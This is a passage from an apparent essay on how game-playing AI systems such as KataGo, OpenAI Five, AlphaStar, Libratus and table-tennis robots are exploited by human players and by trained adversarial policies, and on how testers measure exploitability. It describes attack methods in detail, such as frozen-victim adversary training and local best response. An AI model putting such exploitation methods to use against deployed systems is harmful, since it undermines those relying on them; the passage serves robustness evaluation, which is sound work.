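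The game was still difficult despite the plan. KataGo started a fierce fight in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. In Game 3, which was calmer, Shin built up territory, avoided most fights, and deliberately played slightly inferior moves if they made the position simpler. Morse describes this as giving up part of the lead to reduce the number of things that could go wrong.

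Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and won game 2 by 4.5, so he gave up about 14 points on balance, or roughly a tenth of a point for each of his moves. In game 3 he gave up only about seven. Morse notes that this is close to the normal komi, but he doesn't believe it means Shin could have kept an even game close. A player with a large lead can avoid complications and still win. In an even game, Shin would have had to win points from KataGo, which he could not have done by simplifying.

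Shin's wins differ in several ways from an exploit, which is a repeatable way of making a system fail. KataGo began in a losing position, correctly evaluated it as losing, and failed to recover. In the cyclic attack, by contrast, KataGo rates its position as winning until shortly before it loses a large group. Shin's approach also required extraordinary skill, which the trained adversary lacks. Other professionals know the same joseki and start with the same two stones against FineArt, yet they usually lose.

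Game 2 was still a mild case of playing against a particular program instead of simply playing good Go, because Shin chose the flying knife partly for how KataGo works. A best response to KataGo would probably include many such choices. But the choice helped him keep a lead the handicap had given him, whereas the cyclic attack wins from a level start. His preparation was also easy to upset, since a single unusual opening move was enough to do so in game 1.

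### The tactic that Shin left out

Lantz asked Morse whether the known weakness against ring-shaped groups had contributed to Shin's wins. Morse said it had played no part. Shin could have tried to exploit it, he said, but "that would have been lame, because anyone could do that". This answer shows that the match had an unwritten rule that Shin should win by playing Go well. Morse added that the most obvious versions of the exploit no longer work because KataGo has since trained on such positions, though how well that fix holds up is a separate question.

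This expectation limits the match as evidence of robustness. Suppose Shin had discovered a new weakness while training that would win every game, but thought it would be lame to use it. He would have played the same three games, and nobody watching would have learned that the weakness existed. If he had instead spent the three games looking for tricks and found none, that would have been at least some evidence in KataGo's favour.

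Wang and colleagues looked for failures in KataGo by training another program to beat it, which anyone who can download KataGo can do. Shin could have had the same access, but he used KataGo to become better at Go. He did so even with prize money at stake, although a player who cared only about the money would have had good reason to use any trick that worked.

Morse has a strong case. The match was meant to compare the best human Go player with a superhuman program. If Shin had won with the cyclic attack, which a beginner could copy, people would have learned little about how much two stones are worth to the best human player. Excluding such tactics therefore made the match a better test of skill. Morse also finds adversarial strategies "kind of boring", because developers can train the next version to withstand them. He compares looking for them to looking for the mistakes of a human champion,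 who will of course make some.

I think the comparison with a human champion is limited, because a person can respond to a weakness during the match. Shin lost badly on 17 July and had a different plan two days later. A program with fixed weights will keep making the same mistake until its developers find out and retrain it, and so will every other copy of that version. Morse believes that KataGo has many more patterns of error, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He may be right that finding them would add little to Go as a game. But those errors matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to rely on a system, since an attacker has no reason to avoid a method just because other people find it lame.

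Games also differ in which tactics people accept as fair. Few people thought Kasparov had cheated in 1997 when he opened with an odd pawn move to confuse the machine. Chess fans might have been less tolerant if the move had led to a series of easy wins. It therefore helps to know what the players considered acceptable, as well as what the written rules allowed.

### Was Shin the first human to win?

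Several headlines presented the result as a historic first. The Korean newspaper 서울신문 titled its report on game 2 *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026), calling Shin the first human to break through the KataGo barrier, and mentioned the handicap only in the summary below the title. PC Gamer's headline went further: *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

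Taken literally, neither claim is correct. Kasparov won a series in 1996 against Deep Blue, one of the most advanced chess machines of its time. People had also beaten KataGo before. A strong amateur on Wang's team learned the cyclic attack from the adversary's games and used it to beat a KataGo-based program without a handicap or computer help. Those matches were unofficial and the method was the kind that Morse calls lame, but the headlines omit both restrictions.

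천 is more careful, describing Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap. That is accurate for game 2, and after game 3 it is also fair to call him the first to win an official match against KataGo on those terms. The handicap makes this a different achievement from Lee's win in game 4 against AlphaGo. AlphaGo was a weaker program, but Lee played without a handicap and had the same amount of time.

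## What happens when opponents can play again and again

Shin Jin-seo lost his first game against KataGo, changed his plan and won the next two. He had only three games, so he could experiment only in games that counted. Other contests let people experiment much more, and in some of them thousands of strangers could play the same program and tell each other what worked. OpenAI tested each of two systems for the video game Dota 2 in both a showcase against professionals and open play.

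| Contest | Games | Main restriction or change |
|---|---|---|
| One-on-one Dota 2 bot against professionals, 2017 | 2 to 10 per player | OpenAI updated the bot between matches |
| The same bot against visitors, 2017 | Over 1,000 | Visitors could win by any means |
| OpenAI Five against the team OG, 2019 | 2 | 17 of 117 characters |
| OpenAI Five against the public, 2019 | 7,257 | 17 of 117 characters |
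| AlphaStar against two StarCraft II professionals, 2018 | 5 per player | One map, and a new agent for every game |
| Libratus against four poker professionals, 2017 | 120,000 hands | The developers patched it overnight |
| Google DeepMind's table tennis robot, 2024 | 3 per player | The robot could not serve |
| Sony's table tennis robot Ace, 2026 | Usually one day of matches per player | Official rules |

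### OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each side also has computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. OpenAI started with a simpler one-on-one version. In August 2017, its bot beat the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's biggest tournament. OpenAI's announcement, *Dota 2*, said the bot had been undefeated against many top professionals over the previous week.

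OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives a daily record of its bot's matches against professionals. On Monday, Pajkatt won one of his three games by buying a magic wand unusually early. The bot chose its items from a few dozen approved combinations, so in self-play it had never met an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added that combination to the list. On Wednesday the bot beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0. After more training, it beat Sumail, the leading one-on-one specialist, 6–0 on Thursday. Sumail called it unbeatable, but he also played Wednesday's version and won 2–1. OpenAI could therefore fix a weakness that one professional had found before the bot played the next.

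OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot, and they tried to beat it any way they could. They found three kinds of exploit. In the strangest, which involved hardly any fighting, a player got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as they appeared, and repeated this until dozens were trailing around the map. Without its creeps, the bot slowly lost its defensive tower. Another method used two cheap items to gain a speed advantage and an early kill. The third, which took a lot of skill, was to land several damaging spells in the opening moments.

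Ordinary visitors found several repeatable ways to beat a bot that had just shut out two of the best players in the world. OpenAI did not report how many games the visitors won, so the success rate of each exploit is unknown. Leading the creeps away worked because the bot had trained against copies of itself, which had no reason to try it. OpenAI expected to fix these particular problems as easily as the wand problem. It thought the five-player game would be harder, because a system would routinely have to cope with "totally weird and wacky situations".

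### OpenAI Five against the champions and the public

OpenAI Five, which played the full team game, lost its matches at The International in 2018. OpenAI then gave it eight times as much training, and on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0.

The match used a reduced version of the game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report that OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes and that they removed items which let a player control several units at once. There are about 4.9 million ways to give each team five of the 17 heroes, compared with about 22 quadrillion using all 117. OpenAI (2019) had trained the system with up to 25 heroes, but with the added heroes it reached only about the 95th percentile of players, well short of professional level. The restriction therefore kept opponents away from a large part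 of the game where the system was known to be weaker or could not play.

OG also had very little time to learn. One of its players, Johan Sundstein, told reporters that the team had felt sure of winning the first game and thought they "just had to split them up" (The Register, 2019), but they had only one more game in which to try this.

Five days later, OpenAI let anyone play the system for just over three days in an event called Arena. Berner and colleagues designed it to test whether unusual play could consistently exploit the system. OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams, winning 7,215 games and losing 42, a win rate of 99.4%. However, 3,140 of those wins came from people abandoning the game, sometimes straight after the teams had chosen their heroes. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. The win rate barely changes, but serious attempts to find a weakness were far fewer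 than the total number of games, since a team that quits at the start learns almost nothing.

The losses were very unevenly spread. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten times. The other 28 teams shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. (Engadget adds that three other teams won three games in a row, which can't be right if the other figures are, because the total would then be at least 44.)

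According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the ten wins were consecutive and came from a consistent strategy of "split-pushing", or attacking several parts of the map at once. This was close to what Sundstein had suggested, and it fits Berner and colleagues' description of the system's style, which relied heavily on large group battles. At the system's average loss rate, winning ten straight games by luck is practically impossible. The team had found an exploit, was exceptionally good, or, probably, some of both.

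If the strategy was an exploit, few other teams used it. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that players had worked together to catalogue weaknesses but that nobody found the "easy-to-execute exploits" common in hand-written bots. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, which quotes him, reports that the 115 players who beat the system had an average rating of 6,500. In OpenAI's 2017 figures, 58% of players were rated below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500. The winners were therefore very strong players, whereas in 2017 a visitor could beat OpenAI's earlier bot by leading creeps around the map. This is evidence that the later system was harder to exploit, at least with those 17 heroes.

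But three days is a short time for people to find a strategy, practise it as a team and teach it to others. It took 459 games for anyone to win, and teams played only 2.3 games on average. OpenAI then retired the system, so nobody could find out whether split-pushing would have spread or whether more training would have stopped it.

OpenAI later trained a second agent from scratch with the final version of its code, and that agent won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. It was a stronger player in general and had not trained to attack OpenAI Five. Its results show that the public's 0.6% success rate was weak evidence of how often a better opponent could win.

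### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and scout for an opponent whose units are mostly hidden. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that all ten games used the same map and only one of the game's three races, Protoss. TLO normally played Zerg.

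In each five-game match, the professional faced a different agent in every game. DeepMind had trained a large population of agents, called a league, and drew its players from the most effective mixture it had found. This is a sensible defence, since a mixture of strategies is harder to exploit than any one of them, but it meant that a weakness MaNa noticed in the first game might not exist in the second. The 10–0 score is therefore evidence about the mixture, and only weak evidence of how any one agent would do in a rematch.

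DeepMind then arranged a live exhibition game in January 2019, which MaNa won. Earlier agents could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while this one had to move a camera like a human player. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* attributes the win to MaNa's careful scouting and choice of units, which countered the agent's reliance on a single unit type, the Stalker.

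The camera is the obvious explanation for the loss, but the agent was also a prototype with seven days of training, and MaNa now had five games' experience of AlphaStar's style. A single game can't show how much each of these mattered. DeepMind's internal ratings put the camera version almost level with the others, but those ratings came from games between agents, so they can't show whether the camera made the agent easier for a person to outmanoeuvre.

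#### The dispute over speed

Critics questioned whether AlphaStar had won through strategy or through superhuman control of its units. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and reacted after about 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that better decisions explained the wins. Five days after the announcement, it clarified that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

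An average over a whole game hides such bursts, but a battle lasting only seconds may decide the game. The Verge Today's *Google deepmind ai starcraft 2 victory* reports that commentators saw AlphaStar direct units in three places at once with a precision they considered impossible for people. This kind of advantage can conceal strategic weaknesses, because an opponent who loses every battle has no chance to exploit them.

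#### Exploiters in training and strangers on the ladder

DeepMind knew that StarCraft professionals had beaten earlier programs by provoking mistakes, and it built a search for such mistakes into training. In the later version of the league, "main agents" were meant for competition. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes "main exploiters", which trained only against the main agents. "League exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the whole population. When an exploiter succeeded, the main agents had to learn to beat it.

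The protection this gave depended on how good the exploiters were. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of a similar system, points out that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with its main agent as training went on. The agent may have had few weaknesses left, or the exploiters may have trained for too short a time, since DeepMind reset each one after adding it to the league. In *TStarBot-X*, exploiters that kept training stayed competitive throughout, which favours the second explanation, although they also faced a different main agent.

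By October 2019, AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league of the public ladder. DeepMind had by then given it a camera view and stricter limits on its actions (DeepMind, 2019). It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know they were facing an AI and played as they would against anyone else. This made the games a fair test of ordinary strength but a poor test of robustness. People who don't know they are playing a program won't try tactics meant for one, and they can't seek it out again to try a better idea.

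### Libratus and three weeks of probing

The poker program Libratus faced much more determined opponents. In January 2017, four specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh. They split $200,000 in prize money according to their results, and they met in the evenings to compare notes and plan what to try next. Libratus finished ahead by about $1.77 million in chips.

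The professionals tried unusual bet sizes, among other tactics. No-limit poker allows too many sizes for a program to prepare for each, so Libratus had worked out its basic strategy for a limited selection and treated other bets as roughly equivalent to those. Its creators, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, had expected opponents to look for mistakes in these approximations. Every night, the program calculated better replies to some of the sizes that the professionals had used most and its strategy covered least well.

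The contest gave the professionals nearly everything that a showcase match lacks: thousands of attempts each, shared findings and money for finding a way to win. Dharna and colleagues note that the professionals also had to adapt to Libratus's very large bets, which were not part of top-level play at the time. Libratus still won comfortably, which is strong evidence that good players could not easily exploit it.

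The Libratus match is weaker evidence about a fixed program. Like Deep Blue in 1997, Libratus could change between sessions, so a bet size that was profitable against it one day might not be the next. Someone who deployed Libratus without the nightly repairs could not expect the same result. Researchers also have more direct ways to measure exploitability in poker.

### Table tennis robots

D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, tested Google DeepMind's robot against 29 people of widely varying ability. Everyone played three games, even if the first two decided the match, so we can see how results changed with experience. The robot won 13 of the 29 matches. It beat every beginner, 55% of intermediate players and none of the advanced ones.

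The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player. Against intermediate players, it did worse in the second game, then improved somewhat in the third. The researchers think the players had become more comfortable by the second game and the better ones had found weak points. The robot was adapting too. It had 17 separately trained skills, such as a fast forehand to the left, and after each rally shot it updated a score for the skill it had used. It seems to have benefited in the third game from what it had learned about the opponent.

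The robot's most useful weakness for opponents was its difficulty with underspin, or backspin. Its return rate fell to about 50% against moderate underspin and quickly to zero as the spin increased, while it still returned 60% of balls with heavy topspin. Only about 9% of the rally shots in its training data had underspin. A safety limit that kept the paddle away from the table also made low balls difficult to return. The developers knew about these problems before the study, but the players had to discover them.

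Players who mentioned underspin after the second or third game were more likely to have won, but they were also more skilled and might have won anyway. Some intermediate players recognised the weakness but couldn't hit the shots needed to exploit it, much as most Arena teams couldn't copy the team with ten wins. The change after the first game may not have come from finding weaknesses, since people were also getting used to an unfamiliar paddle and a large, noisy opponent.

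The rules also made the robot easier to exploit. The robot couldn't serve, so the person always did, and neither side could win or lose a point on the serve. Some skilled players took advantage of this by repeatedly trying risky serves near the limit of what the robot could return. Because failed serves carried no penalty, they could search for a weakness much faster.

#### Sony's Ace

Sony's robot Ace plays at a much higher level. In April 2025, it beat three of five elite players and lost to both of the professionals it faced, according to Will Dunham's Reuters summary of the *Nature* paper *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (2026). Science Japan reports that Ace won seven of its 13 games against the elite players.

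Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, told Sony that he won by using plain "knuckle" serves with little spin. He said Ace returned complicated spin when he served with it, but its returns of the knuckle serves were plainer, and he could attack them. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, acknowledged that professionals are very good at adapting and finding weaknesses, and said Sony was working on this.

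Sony then improved the hardware and retrained Ace, partly on shots from its earlier matches. Between February and April 2026, it won at least one match against seven of eight professionals, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Most of these results come from first meetings. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists only one player, Shiomi, twice. Ace won 75% of its matches against her in February and all of them three weeks later. One player is too few to show a pattern, and Ace may have changed in between.

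A robot's weaknesses may take longer to find than a person's. Hirano said she normally reads an opponent's emotions to decide what to do next, but had no idea what Ace was thinking. A professional who loses on the first day may not have had time to find another way of reading Ace. But Sony also learns from every opponent. Guilherme Maeda, one of its researchers, says in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that new players "reveal flaws that weren't visible before". Stronger opponents' smashes, for example, exposed an error in how the simulator modelled air resistance. Several weeks of rematches against one unchanged version of Ace would show much more clearly whether a professional could find a lasting way to beat it.

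### Access, attempts and shared knowledge

The number of games matters less than whether players can build on earlier ones. Suppose an exploit depends on three separate discoveries, and each has a 1% chance of turning up in any game. If 3,193 teams play two games each and share nothing, the chance that at least one team makes all three discoveries is about 2.5%. If the teams share everything, they will have all three after about 180 games on average, and everyone can use the exploit in the thousands of games that remain. Real discoveries are not this neat, but the example shows why a large crowd of isolated players can miss something that a small group sharing its findings would find.

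Access to the system outside the contest helps opponents in the same way. The StarCraft professionals could not practise against AlphaStar's agents beforehand, and Arena players had only a long weekend with OpenAI Five. Someone with a copy of a program can repeat the same position until a trick works, without losing prize money or warning the developers.

People also have to want to find a weakness, and most KataGo users had no reason to look for one. Libratus and OpenAI Five faced people who were looking for weaknesses, so their records are stronger evidence than a similar period of ordinary use would be. The Generals.io agent falls in between, since one of the strongest human players still had no reliable way to beat it after 256 games.

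Even a determined crowd can examine very little of a complicated game. If every Arena game had lasted 45 minutes, the 7,257 games would total about 227 days of play. OpenAI Five averaged 250 years of self-play a day in training, so it played that much in under four minutes. An attacker who trains a program to look for weaknesses can search at a similar speed and direct every game at the same target.

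## Training an opponent to find a program's weaknesses

Researchers can train a program to look for another program's weaknesses instead of waiting for people to find them. They freeze the system they want to test, called the victim, so that its strategy stays the same, and train an opponent, called the adversary, against it. Because the victim never adapts, the adversary can discover a trick once and then practise it for millions of games. In ordinary self-play, both sides keep changing, so a trick may soon stop working.

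The researchers also have to decide what information the adversary can use. With black-box access, it can only play against the victim and see its actions. With white-box access, it can also use the victim's weights and internal calculations. Some attacks fall in between, such as those that let the adversary look up how likely the victim is to make each possible move. The researchers then train the adversary with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for beating the victim. After training, they freeze the adversary too, run a new set of games, and report its win rate and how much training it needed.

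*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) argues that a frozen victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new problems.

An adversary can be effective against its target without being a good player in general. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a poker experiment in which the best response to an opponent with only mild faults was the most exploitable strategy in the comparison. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. The best response to someone who slightly favours rock is to play paper every time, but anyone else can easily beat a player who does that.

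The method works best in zero-sum games. In a cooperative task, an adversary can hurt the victim just by refusing to cooperate, which *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) calls self-sabotage. Gleave and colleagues similarly avoided tasks like driving, because someone willing to crash their own car can hit even the best possible driver, so the collision would reveal little about how well the victim drives.

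### Why a failed attack proves little

The adversary's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the adversary wins 86% of its games, a best response would win at least that often, apart from sampling error. But if the adversary wins only 5%, the victim may have no serious weakness, or it may have one that the adversary failed to find.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors player, who chose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, is a simple example. A search that tried only rock and scissors would find no way to win on average, so it would estimate the player's exploitability as zero. The true figure is 0.25, which the search would have found by trying paper.

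Even a very strong opponent can fail to show how exploitable a program is. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable program against a badly flawed one in Leduc poker, and the strong program won only 30% of what a best response could have won. An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing, but it doesn't adjust to exploit a particular opponent's mistakes.

Researchers can make a failed attack more informative by first trying the same method on programs with known weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues did this in games small enough to calculate a program's exploitability exactly. Their trained adversaries found about 93% of the true exploitability of a Leduc poker program and 97% of that of a liar's dice program. This is good evidence that the method works in small games, though it may miss far more in a game the size of chess.

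### The robots that won by falling over

Gleave and colleagues applied the method to two-player games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion timesteps. Each adversary trained for 20 million timesteps, or 1.5% to 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary had black-box access to the victim and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

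| Game | Aim | Victims | Adversary's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it | 1 | Won 86%, against 47% for a normal blocker |
| Kick and Defend | A kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper | 3 | Won more often than normal opponents against most victims |
| Sumo Humans | Stay standing until the other robot falls | 3 | Won about 88%, 62% and 45% |
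| Sumo Ants | The same, with four-legged robots | 4 | Did poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then usually fell too, without the two robots touching. The goalkeeping adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In Sumo Humans, where falling over loses the game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell while trying to tackle it. The other two victims coped better, and normal opponents beat them more often than the adversary did.

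The researchers then tested whether the adversary was winning through what the victim could see. They replaced the victim's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position, and used the same adversary without retraining it. The results in You Shall Not Pass were:

| Blocker | Win rate against the normal runner | Win rate against the blinded runner |
|---|---|---|
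| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | About 1% |

Blinding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker, but against the adversary it went from losing most games to winning 99% of them. The adversary hardly obstructed the runner, so a runner that ignored it could go past. Seeing the adversary's body made the normal runner move badly.

The adversary had to find particular positions that made the runner fail, because an unfamiliar opponent, such as one lying on the floor, was not enough. The adversary did produce patterns of activity in the runner's network that were very unlikely in normal play. But a blocker that moved at random produced patterns almost as unusual, and it won less than 1% of its games. A blocker that stayed completely limp also won less than 1%.

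Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. This fits the sumo results, because the adversary's joints determine 24 of the victim's inputs in the humanoid version and only 15 in the ant version. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of inputs, because the two versions also differ in other ways, such as the four-legged ant being harder to topple.

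#### Were the victims just weak?

The victims may have been bad at their games, which would make an adversary's wins unsurprising. Kick and Defend offers some evidence for this, because limp or randomly moving goalkeepers won as many as 30% to 50% of their games, and a competent kicker should rarely lose to a goalkeeper that does nothing.

This is less convincing for the other games, where the same limp and random opponents almost never won. The victims had learned through self-play, which people often expected to make a player robust. Gleave and colleagues showed that self-play could leave serious failures that ordinary opponents didn't expose. But nobody had shown that these victims played close to as well as possible, so the problem might still have disappeared with much better training.

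Answering the objection required attacking a program whose strength was not in doubt. Four of the six researchers later joined Wang and colleagues in attacking KataGo at settings where its play is superhuman.

### Measuring exploitability in poker

Poker researchers had already found that strong programs could be highly exploitable. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, so the leading programs of 2016 worked out a strategy for a simplified version. They treated similar hands as identical and, like Libratus, considered only a few bet sizes. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced a method called local best response to measure how much these simplifications weakened the programs.

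Local best response involves no training. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the victim might hold. Whenever the victim acts, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the victim would act that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100%. Suppose two hands are equally likely, and the victim would raise 80% of the time with one and 20% with the other. If the victim raises, the probabilities become 80% and 20%. This requires much more than black-box access, because the tester must be able to find out what the victim would do with every possible hand.

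The method then chooses its own action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that there will be no further betting after this action and counts folding as worth 0. If w is the chance of winning the hand, P is the money in the pot and c is the cost of calling, then calling is worth

w × P − (1 − w) × c.

A raise of a further amount a may also make the victim fold. If f is the chance of that, and w′ is the chance of winning when the victim stays in, the raise is worth

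f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + a) − (1 − w′) × (c + a)].

The method takes the most valuable action, or folds if no other action is worth more than 0. This is crude because it ignores all later betting. But the method makes only legal moves and never sees the victim's cards, so its average winnings are a lower bound on what a best response would win.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and two earlier entries from the University of Alberta. They measured losses in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 of these units when paying the big blind and 500 when paying the small one, or 750 on average. The winning margin in every match between the top three programs in 2016 was less than 24 units per hand.

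| Victim | Loss per hand if the attacker bets from the start | Loss per hand if the attacker waits for the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Against the opponent best able to exploit it, each of the four programs would lose over four times as much as a player who folded every hand. The competition did not reveal this because the programs all had similar flaws and none was trying to exploit the others. Slumbot also beat Act1 in their match, even though Act1 lost less to the attacker.

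The table also shows how easily a tester could have missed the problem. The columns differ only in that the attacker in the second one checked or called during the first two betting rounds. When the attacker bet from the start, it tended to commit its money too early or make the victim fold. Someone who tried only the first version would have found both Hyperborean programs less exploitable than a player who always folds.

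### Adding a trained search

Local best response depends on rules designed for poker. Approximate best response, a method by Timbers and colleagues, replaces those rules with a neural network and tree search that learn to exploit the victim. It works in almost any two-player zero-sum game, but the search needs access to the victim's policy.

They compared the two methods in a simplified form of Texas hold'em, using victims simple enough that the most an opponent could win was known exactly. Against a victim that acted at random, the trained method found 99% of the possible winnings and local best response found 65%. Against a victim that always called, the trained method found 69% and local best response found 99%. Local best response does well against this victim because it assumes that all future betting will consist of checks and calls, which is how the victim plays. Both methods give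 lower bounds on how much a victim can lose, so a tester can run both and keep the larger result.

Timbers and colleagues also attacked their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go. In chess, their adversary could beat a version from early in training but not later ones. The researchers think it failed because it never won a game by chance, which left it with no successes to learn from. The later versions weren't especially strong. Even with search, the best could beat Stockfish only at strength settings up to level 5. The adversary's failure to beat them is therefore poor evidence that they were hard to exploit.

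The Go adversary learned to win no matter how much search the victim used. It kept playing until the board was nearly full, and the victim then passed because it confidently predicted a win. The computer scoring system left dead stones on the board and gave the game to the adversary, whereas human players would have removed those stones and counted a win for the victim. This was a real failure because the victim's predictions were wrong under the rules the programs were using, but it would matter much less to someone who planned to use the program against people. Testers therefore need to look at how an adversary wins before interpreting its win rate.

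### Recent tests in card and fighting games

ByteRL, the 2022 champion of Legends of Code and Magic, had also beaten a top-10 player from China in the commercial card game Hearthstone. In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) trained an adversary against it. They first recorded more than 125,000 games in which ByteRL played itself and trained a network to copy the roughly 3.5 million decisions in them. They then used reinforcement learning to turn this imitation into an opponent that beat the original. ByteRL's weights were public, but Haluška and Schmid chose techniques that would also work with only black-box access. ByteRL chose the decks for both sides, so the attack covered only the battle part of the game.

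Rubin later repeated this attack on ByteRL before trying it on the new agent, which searches through possible turns. The attacker's win rate against ByteRL settled at 90.1%, almost the same as the original 90.4%, which confirmed that the attack was working. Against the new agent, it settled at 61.9%, about 28 points lower, even though the new agent had won only 50.5% of its games against ByteRL.

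The new agent considered 64 possible arrangements of the hidden cards in its games against ByteRL, but only 16 in this attack. When Rubin attacked the agent with 64 arrangements, the adversary won 69.3% of games, which reduces the gap to about 21 points. The larger search might have made the agent easier to exploit, but Rubin ran only one attack at each setting, so the difference between 61.9% and 69.3% may be due to luck.

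Trained attackers have been even more successful in Street Fighter. Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, compared five ways of training two players against each other, plus a program that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the results. Each method produced separate policies for the left and right sides of the screen:

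| Training method | Elo, left / right | Attacker's win rate, left / right |
|---|---|---|
| League training, similar to AlphaStar's | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Training against an equilibrium mixture of earlier players | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Training against all earlier versions equally | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Both sides learning at once | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Both sides learning at once, one more slowly | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
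| Built-in opponent only | Not rated | 99% / 99% |

The left-side player from league training is rated about 600 Elo points above the one that trained against all earlier versions equally, so it should win about 97% of their games. But an attacker trained for the purpose beat the league-trained player 94% of the time and the other every time. League training also used about 14 times as many steps as the method in which both sides learned at once, but its players resisted attack little or no better.

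These programs weren't superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent could beat most of them. People could also beat them with the low kicks described earlier, although the programs did defend when a person attacked. The comparison is most useful as evidence that a player can be rated far above similar players and still be almost as easy to exploit.

### How a test can make a program look safer than it is

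#### Access

An adversary may fail because the tester hasn't given it information or moves that a real attacker would have. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, measured the effect of information using a different kind of attack, which removes some of the victim's legal actions. In Leduc poker, the victim averaged −2.30 per hand when the attacker could see the victim's private card, −1.71 when the attacker had only public information, and −0.98 when actions were removed at random. A test that gives the adversary too little access could therefore understate the damage considerably.

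Restricting the adversary's moves can have an even larger effect. Lisý and Bowling tested a poker program that distinguished between all possible hands but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. When local best response used the same few sizes, it lost 536 units per hand, so the program looked very hard to exploit, even though an exact best response using those sizes would have won 90. With 56 bet options, local best response won 2,403.

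#### Budget

A victim that beats an adversary early in the adversary's training can still lose to it later. In the Go tests by Timbers and colleagues, the adversary took much longer to find an exploit when the victim searched more, but it still found one. If the researchers had stopped early, they might have concluded that extra search had fixed the weakness. A graph of the adversary's win rate over training time would show whether it was still improving when training ended.

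A flat graph is not conclusive either, because an adversary that never wins may make no progress at all. Large attacks also take a lot of computing power. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's specialised AI processors for a day. When an exact calculation is possible, it is faster and more reliable. Even in Leduc poker, the trained method took 150 seconds to do what an exact calculation could do in 30 millionths of a second.

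#### Starting point

An adversary that starts with random moves may never beat a competent victim, as probably happened in chess. Starting with a copy of the victim, as Haluška and Schmid did, gives the adversary some wins to learn from. But it may keep the search close to normal play, and a copy of a competent runner would be unlikely to discover that it could win by lying on the floor. Gleave and colleagues thought their random start helped because it probably put the adversary outside the range of opponents the victim had learned to handle.

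Testers can also encourage the adversary to explore. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023) attributes the inefficiency of earlier attacks to poor exploration and gives the adversary extra rewards for behavior such as reaching a wider range of situations.

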